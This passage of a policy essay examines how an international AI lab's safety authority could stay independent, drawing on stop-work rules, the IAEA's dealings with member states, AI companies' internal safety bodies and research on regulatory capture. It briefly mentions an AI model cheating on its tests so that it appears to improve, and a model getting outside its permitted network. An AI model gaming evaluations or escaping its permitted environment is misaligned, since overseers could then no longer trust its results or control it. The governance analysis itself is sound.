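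Stopping still costs money. Pausing a run on 100,000 chips would waste $200,000 an hour, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour. The water company's experience suggests that the lab could lower that cost by keeping other approved jobs ready to run on the chips. Staff would then find it easier to stop a run, because the chips could be used for other work instead of sitting idle.

A lab could also copy Toyota's distinction between calling for help and stopping the line. Any employee could call the safety authority's duty officer about an odd result, and the run would stop when the model was next saved unless the officer had cleared the result by then. If a model had got outside its permitted network, the run would stop immediately. The authority would need enough staff on duty to answer within minutes, and should not count false alarms against the people who raise them. An employee who objects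 to an approved plan, rather than to something happening during a run, needs a slower route, such as NASA's formal dissent procedure.

Recognising the danger is the harder problem. A sailor can see that a plane is out of position, but an AI engineer may see only an ambiguous test score, much like the pressure reading at Macondo. A model that has learned to cheat on its tests may appear to be improving. The engineer also has less personal reason to be cautious than a rig worker, who would be among the first hurt.

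Giving every worker the right to stop work is worthwhile in an international AI lab, mainly because it takes little effort to provide and workers might catch something the authority has missed. It cannot replace the hold points, which apply even when nobody on the team is worried. If nobody on a large project calls a stop for a year, the authority should find out whether staff are afraid to.

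## How independent is the IAEA's inspectorate from its member states?

Most of the safety bodies described so far answered to one company or one government. The IAEA's inspectors work for 180 member states, and many of the facilities they check belong to those states. A safety authority in an international AI lab would be in a similar position, except that it could stop work, while IAEA inspectors can only report what they find.

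### What the inspectors do and whom they answer to

The inspectors' work, known as safeguards, is meant to detect whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It is separate from the agency's nuclear safety standards, which aim to prevent accidents. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. They call an unbroken record of the material "continuity of knowledge". If they lose it, they have to reconstruct what happened during the gap, relying partly on the operator's own accounts.

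An inspector who finds a breach tells the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. Under Article XII of the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the Board must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance to the state, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

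Article VII of the IAEA's Statute bars the Director General and staff from seeking or receiving instructions "from any source external to the Agency". Member states promise not to try to influence them. In the IAEA's *Oath of Office*, the Director General also swears to refuse instructions from any government.

The word "external" does not cover the Board, which is part of the agency and has authority and control over the Director General under the same article. Eighteen governments voting together on the Board can therefore give him orders that no single government may give. An AI lab that copied this wording would protect its safety authority from ministries, but not from a governing board on which the same ministries sit.

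### How governments can limit an inspection

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Director General proposes inspectors by name, and the country may refuse any of them. It can also have an inspector's permission to work there withdrawn later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

Iran used this power in September 2023 against several inspectors whom the IAEA (2023) described as among its most experienced, with unique knowledge of enrichment technology. Together with an earlier withdrawal, this removed about a third of the core group working in Iran, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. Iran's foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023)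 reports. The inspectors therefore lost access because of Iran's dispute with these governments, even though they were forbidden to take orders from them. VOA reports that the agency accepted that Iran was allowed to do this but called the way it did so unprecedented.

States also negotiate how much access inspectors get. Routine inspections mostly cover what a country has declared. Before 1991, Iraq carried out part of a secret weapons programme in buildings that inspectors did not enter at Tuwaitha, a research centre they visited regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to adopt it. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

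Governments also set the agency's budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. The agency's usual method would have raised the budget by 3.8% in each of the two years to keep up with prices, but member states refused, which took €51.0 million out of the proposed budget. The G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, complained that the frozen budget for 2027 amounted to another 3.8% cut.

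Verification receives €171.4 million of the 2026 operating budget, or 39%. The agency lists another €40.2 million of running costs and €11.1 million of capital spending on verification that the regular budget does not cover, so it depends on voluntary contributions for nearly a quarter of its planned verification spending. Nuclear security, which protects material from theft and sabotage, depends on them for about 85%. Donors can earmark these contributions, so a government can hold down the general budget and still pay for the projects it likes. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary republished from an Australian policy journal, warns that this risks giving donors disproportionate influence, though it gives no example of a donor changing the result of an inspection.

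A large contributor can apply pressure just by paying late. The United States contributes the most, with a base rate of 25% under the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Pearls and Irritations names the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the budget, among those that had not paid. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years behind, so a government can cause a cash crisis long before it faces a penalty.

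### North Korea refuses a special inspection

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Analysis of samples taken by inspectors indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, that appeared to hold undeclared waste.

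In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix asked North Korea for a special inspection, which lets inspectors go beyond the places covered by routine visits. North Korea replied that the sites he wanted inspected were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and objected to the agency's use of American intelligence. Blix had the American photographs shown to the Board, which supported his request. North Korea then announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

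The United States settled the dispute by negotiating an agreement directly with North Korea in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production and inspectors monitored the freeze, but the agreement put off the access Blix wanted by years, and inspectors never got it. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The agency's own measurements had exposed the false declaration, and Blix pursued it even though he must have known that North Korea might walk out. Governments decided to trade away the inspection he had requested. The trade may well have been sensible, since the freeze lasted eight years and a confrontation could have led to war. But the failed request may have made the agency more cautious. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria allowed one visit to the site and refused to let inspectors return, but the agency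 did not request a special inspection. An AI lab's safety authority might become just as reluctant to use its veto if the member states bargained away its first one.

### Iraq and the inspectors on loan

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. An IAEA team took on the nuclear work. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. It relied heavily on experts seconded by governments, which usually went on paying them. Governments also supplied intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons and UNSCOM could not find all of them on its own.

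UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also used the inspections to spy on Iraq's military and on the security services protecting Saddam Hussein. The *Washington Post* reported that some of this had happened without UNSCOM's knowledge. A few weeks earlier, the United States and Britain had bombed targets in Iraq that included some of those security services.

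UNSCOM's inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq never let them back. Iraq had obstructed them since 1991, so the spying was not the only reason. But the spying supported an accusation that Iraq had made for years, and it helped Security Council members who wanted to end UNSCOM. At the end of 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Blix, who led the new body, still accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that it give them none in return.

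An AI lab would have the same difficulty with engineers on loan to its safety authority. The engineers would see how the most advanced models work, and their home governments would want that information. Even if none of them passed anything on, management could cite the possibility to deny them access to the models.

### Contradicting the United States in 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing for war. American officials said Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents describing the Niger deal were not authentic. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. He also reported that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that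 three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began 13 days after ElBaradei's report. The American-led search that followed found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991.

The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but gave up after finding too little support on the IAEA's Board, which reappointed him in 2005. In 2002, by contrast, member states had voted out the head of the chemical weapons agency at American urging. ElBaradei's findings on Iraq did not prevent the war, but they are the clearest example of the agency resisting pressure, because they contradicted its largest contributor when the stakes were highest and turned out to be right. Having many member states probably helped, since no single government could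 dismiss the Director General.

### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Since 2019, Iran had not fully cooperated with inspectors asking about nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, as the Board recalled a year later in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the finding, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States later joined the attacks. Israel must have planned its attack well before the vote, but the timing made it easy for Iran to present the agency as an accomplice. In late June Iran suspended cooperation under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security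 Council* (2026).

By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and all field inspections stopped until around the start of June, when inspectors made a routine visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that month, in a statement published by the IAEA (2026), that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites.

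That material includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and Grossi has warned that it could be enough for ten bombs. The agency does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began in June 2025 and had to cancel.

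The Board waited 15 months after its finding before reporting Iran to the Security Council, even though the Statute requires such a report. In June 2026 it still resolved only that it was ready to address the report's "timing and content". It voted for the referral on 9 September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Ulyanov (2026) had already told the Board in June, in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, that Russia disputed the legal validity of the Director General's report.

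Grossi briefed the Council in October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Board had reported Iran by the same procedure once before, in 2006, when the great powers still agreed. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

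By November 2026, Iran was refusing to discuss monitoring while the American president threatened to attack its nuclear sites again. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", and that Grossi said the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The four governments cited Grossi's view that there was no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites, but Iran's ambassador had called safe access to them "materially impossible".

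Iran has also asked the agency to keep its information confidential, complaining that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran has every reason to want to hide evidence of non-compliance, but its worry about leaks has some basis. The Associated Press learned of Iran's letter from a confidential IAEA report, which it saw on the day the agency circulated the report to member states.

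### Were the findings the agency's own?

Grossi has also disagreed publicly with powerful members. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, he said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. His statement weakened the case for the attack, although he had spent months criticising Iran for failing to cooperate.

The evidence about his predecessor, Yukiya Amano, is less flattering. A 2009 American diplomatic cable, later published by WikiLeaks, reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. He was about to take office after a close election in which the United States had supported him. The cable is an American diplomat's account of a private conversation, and it does not show that anyone altered an inspector's results. But a Director General decides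 which questions to pursue and how strongly to word a report, and outsiders would struggle to detect bias in those choices.

Wanting another post can create similar pressure. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for that job. Both Iran and its opponents might wonder whether his candidacy affects his reports, even if it does not.

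The inspectors' measurements are probably better protected from member states' influence than their leaders' judgement is. Several laboratories can analyse the same sample, so a false result would be fairly easy to expose. A safety authority testing AI models would have less protection, because experts disagree about what many test results mean. More of its conclusions would depend on judgement, the area in which the IAEA's independence is hardest to verify.

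The IAEA has generally been able to reach its own conclusions, even when they angered powerful members. It has had much less control over whether its inspectors could enter sites and whether anyone acted on their findings. Governments might never have accepted safeguards on other terms, since few would let foreign officials shut down a national nuclear plant. States founding an AI lab might agree to give its safety authority more power, because it would oversee a shared project rather than their own facilities.

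Hold points, where a project needs the authority's permission to continue, would give the authority its main advantage over IAEA inspectors. When Iran shuts inspectors out, nothing in the safeguards system automatically stops it from using its nuclear material. At a hold point, a government that kept the authority's staff out of a data centre would delay the project it was paying for. Hold points would not stop a member state that had already copied a model's weights from continuing the work at home without permission, and the authority might know as little about that work as the IAEA knows about the plant at Isfahan.

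## How have safety bodies inside AI companies fared?

The safety bodies inside AI companies are the closest existing equivalents to the authority a shared lab would need, because they judge the same kind of model under the same pressure to finish it. Unlike IAEA inspectors, some of them can forbid a release, at least formally. OpenAI has the most eventful record. In 2023 its board had far more power than any safety committee, but its attempt to use that power failed within five days.

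### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which was ready to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors had agreed to leave the board.

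The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman was not a safety veto. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, management had sidelined the board long before the directors tried to remove him.

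Dismissing the chief executive threatened every employee's job and shares. Holding back a single model would have threatened much less, and staff might have accepted it. The directors also hurt their own cause by explaining so little, since employees who might have sympathised had no other account to weigh against Altman's.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board with the narrower power to review releases, but it was easy to bypass. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without going to the board first. Microsoft initially denied this, then acknowledged it in 2024.

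### The promised fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down requests for much less.

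The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of computing power used in training at four to five times a year. If a company's total capacity grew that fast, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be about 1% of the total two years later. OpenAI had set no public timetable for delivery, and nobody outside management could enforce the promise.

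The team did research and had no veto, so its failure did not lead to the release of any particular model. But management could weaken a safety authority in the same way, by denying it chips, without disputing its powers.

### What OpenAI has set up since

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September it re-formed the committee without him and with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, secured commitments about the committee before agreeing not to object to the change.

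Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

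The committee is less independent of the company than this suggests. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to have at least two such directors, including Kolter, within a year. Even then, most of the nonprofit's directors, who choose the committee, could also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

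The agreement with California gives the state a role in protecting the committee. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must notify the state before making material changes to the committee's authority, although the text does not expressly require the state's consent. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, counts 20 concessions. It calls the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

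Both agreements explicitly address halting releases. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models, but neither agreement sets a hold point before a training run or a model's first use inside the company.

Most decisions go first to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" or to stop a release. The board can reverse decisions. The Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, review decisions and stop a release, but it depends largely on information from others.

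The standard that the advisory group applies can also change. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The rule is understandable in a competitive market, but it lets less careful developers influence OpenAI's limits.

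OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, still refers to the same decision-making rules. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

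The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that separate senior people now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. It is unclear whether any single team still looks at the risks together. The committee relies on this work, but management could reorganise it this way without changing the committee's formal powers.

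### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, has trustees who hold no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. A special class of share lets them choose a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority, but they cannot veto a model themselves. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

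Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is closer to a safety authority. Under the company's 2024 policy, the officer approved training and deployment decisions jointly with the chief executive, checked that the company followed its own rules, and received reports of violations. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan has the technical knowledge and standing to be heard, which NASA's safety staff lacked before the Columbia accident. But he also helps lead the research he would have to stop, and he owns part of the company.

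The rules the officer enforces have also become looser. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones might take the lead.

Google DeepMind's safety reviewers are mostly its own executives. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework named both councils among the bodies that could approve a response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. Neither council has a publicly documented veto that binds Google's leadership. DeepMind's founders, who wanted more independence from Google, secured a promise of an ethics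 board when Google bought the company in 2014, but Google never published the board's membership. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had rejected years of requests for a more independent legal structure.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI is known to have given a board committee express power to halt a release.

### What the written rules commit companies to

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), which scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

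The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a framework combining the best practices would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

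These scores measure only what companies had written down, so a company with a strong but undocumented safety team would score badly, and one that ignored its well-written policy would score well. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's lead predates its February 2026 policy rewrite. Still, unclear wording about vetoes is a weakness even in a well-run company, because people will argue over what it means when they most need to decide quickly.

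An internal audit department would address part of the problem. It checks whether an organisation's controls work and reports to the board instead of management. Gomez and colleagues set out how an AI developer could build one. Auditors could test the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's decision-making, including its release gates and overrides. Tests of the models give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

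The proposal lists its own limits. Auditors who see technical details create a security risk, and frequent audits slow down the teams they examine. Genuine independence is hard to maintain in a fast-moving company still led by its founders. Major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out before a yearly audit arrives.

A competent auditor with no power to stop anything could still have told OpenAI's board fairly quickly whether the superalignment team was getting the computing power it had been promised. The public found out only after the team's leaders had resigned. A shared lab could similarly use auditors to check that management carries out the safety authority's orders and gives it what it was promised.

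### Has any of these bodies stopped a model?

None of these bodies is publicly known to have blocked or delayed a model over management's objections in 2025 or 2026. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

AI companies have delayed and paused models, but they have presented these as company decisions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI did not credit a safety body with that pause or with the longer ones that followed. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led to the delay of GPT-6.1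 Astra in September.

The lack of published refusals is hard to interpret. A committee that never refuses a proposal may be working well, because managers expect it to reject weak proposals and hold them back. Or it may be approving whatever it receives. Outsiders cannot tell which from the published record, and neither could the citizens of the countries that owned a shared lab. The lab could help them tell by publishing how often its safety authority refused proposals and how often management withdrew a proposal or changed it after questions.

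### What would differ in a lab owned by states

A state-owned lab would have no share sale to unite its staff against a safety decision. But a member government or a private company could still offer to hire the engineers and continue the work elsewhere, a threat similar to the one that defeated OpenAI's board. The founding governments could reduce this risk by promising in the treaty not to recruit the lab's staff while a stop order is in force, though they could not bind companies in other countries. Governments might also want a model released for reasons such as military advantage, and it would be harder to make them consider only the mission than it is with company directors.

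The treaty could give the authority a more secure basis than company policy does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, and finds that frontier labs' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. A company can rewrite such commitments on its own, as Anthropic did. But Rost also notes that overseers must be able to evaluate what they oversee. That becomes harder as models grow more capable, whatever the legal basis.

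California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the 2025 agreement, but an international lab would probably have no equivalent official overseeing it. The treaty would need to name a tribunal and let the safety authority bring cases there itself. Otherwise the authority would have to persuade a member state to act for it, and that state might prefer that the model be released.

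Secrecy could do the most damage. The public learned about the missing computing power at OpenAI because former employees spoke to reporters or posted online. At a lab doing classified work, the same disclosure could be a crime. The treaty should therefore require the authority to publicly report any broken promise of resources and any override of its decisions, with technical secrets removed. It should also protect staff who report such problems to the authority.

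## Who is likelier to capture the authority, member states or the lab's management?

Managers were the main threat to the safety staff at NASA and OpenAI, while governments were the main threat to the IAEA's inspectors. A safety authority in an international lab would face both threats, and several of the usual protections against one would strengthen the other.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that the regulation works mainly for its benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Many of Stigler's examples were companies that welcomed strict rules because the rules kept rivals out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not allowed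 any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The few existing airlines each gained a great deal, while millions of passengers each lost too little to organise against it.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled mathematically how a regulator could help a company without Congress noticing. The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress, which pays the company, does not. The regulator investigates and sometimes finds proof. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide it by reporting that it found nothing. A low-cost company would want the regulator to do this, because Congress would then pay the company more than it needs.

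Suppose that hiding the proof is worth S to the company, and that giving the agency one dollar of benefit costs the company 1 + λ dollars, where λ reflects obstacles such as bribery laws. The agency can then gain at most S/(1 + λ) by staying silent. If S is $10 million and λ is 4, Congress has to make an honest report worth at least $2 million to the agency. Congress can also reduce S by weakening the company's financial incentives to cut costs, and Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of collusion leads it to do so.

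In an AI lab, the hidden proof would be evidence that a model is dangerous, and S would be management's gain from going ahead. A large release-day bonus for the director would raise S and make the authority's silence more valuable to management. The founders should therefore consider management's pay as well as the authority's.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for proving capture. The accuser must say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could refute, and show that policy moved away from it toward a special interest. The accuser must also show that the interest group acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change, so showing that a company benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest among American cases,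 but even there they find deliberate influence hard to prove.

They also distinguish degrees of capture. Regulation still does some good under weak capture, but under strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator. Capture can also loosen rules instead of tightening them, which they call corrosive capture. An AI lab's management would want this kind, while a rival government might want the kind Stigler described, in which strict rules hold back a competitor.

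Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases of capture. It is a good standard for deciding whether to abolish an authority, but founders designing one can act on weaker evidence because they only need to know how capture could happen.

### How management could do it

Management would produce most of the evidence that the authority reads and decide when to submit it. It could also reward or pressure the authority's staff. Besides bribes, Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendships, pressure through elected officials, and refraining from public criticism as ways to influence a regulator. A lab director could use these four without breaking a rule.

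People can influence a regulator without striking a bargain with it. Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social networks. In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. The authority's examiners would share much more with the lab's engineers than random assignment to the same group. They might have studied together, and an examiner might well regard the engineers as the better scientists. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that such ties decided a policy.

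Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, surveyed staff at the two Dutch financial supervisors, who had worked in the financial industry for an average of 4.9 years. Those who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, for example by taking criticism of it as a personal insult. Those who identified with it more reported doing their supervisory work less well, except when they also identified strongly with being a supervisor. The effects were modest, and the survey measured performance by asking people how their boss would rate them, so it does not show that anyone went easy on a bank. The results do suggest that an AI safety authority could hire from AI companies more safely if examining were a profession with its own training and standing.

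Management's most obvious way to tempt examiners is with jobs, since someone who can judge a frontier model can probably also help build one. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows why a company may prefer to offer future jobs rather than bribes. Its hiring is public, so regulators can trust it to reward leniency. The director of an AI lab would not have to promise examiners anything if the last three to leave had all joined the research staff at twice the salary.

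### Boeing's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks on airliners. Boeing has had the present form of this arrangement since 2009. More than 1,000 people in Boeing's unit for this work approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA while Boeing pays them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A joint review by American and foreign aviation authorities found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

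The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that Boeing staff planned in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing also had simulator data showing that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and the pilot called the results catastrophic. Several employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

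The 2013 plan nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Boeing's own documents record the motive. But Boeing already employed these inspectors, and they had little of the managerial independence that NASA requires of its software checkers, so nobody had to capture them in the usual sense.

Congress changed the law in 2020. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new employee who will act on its behalf at an aircraft designer. The law also protects their right to talk to the FAA directly and lets the agency fine supervisors who interfere with them. In 2021 Boeing moved the unit's management away from its design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the inspectors.

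The same law set up an expert panel to examine the results. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), drew on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in pay decisions and furlough rankings. Some inspectors who had raised concerns described changes to their assignments that they had not requested. Others rarely dealt with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

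FAA staff also told the panel that, in some disputes, Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the inspectors and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. An AI lab's director could similarly bypass an examiner's objections by privately persuading the head of the authority.

The panel did not investigate the crashes, and its interviews cannot show how common retaliation was. Boeing also provided no measurements of whether its reforms were working when the panel asked for them.

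The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). According to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the agency's head cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days. In 2019 the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each new 787. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks.

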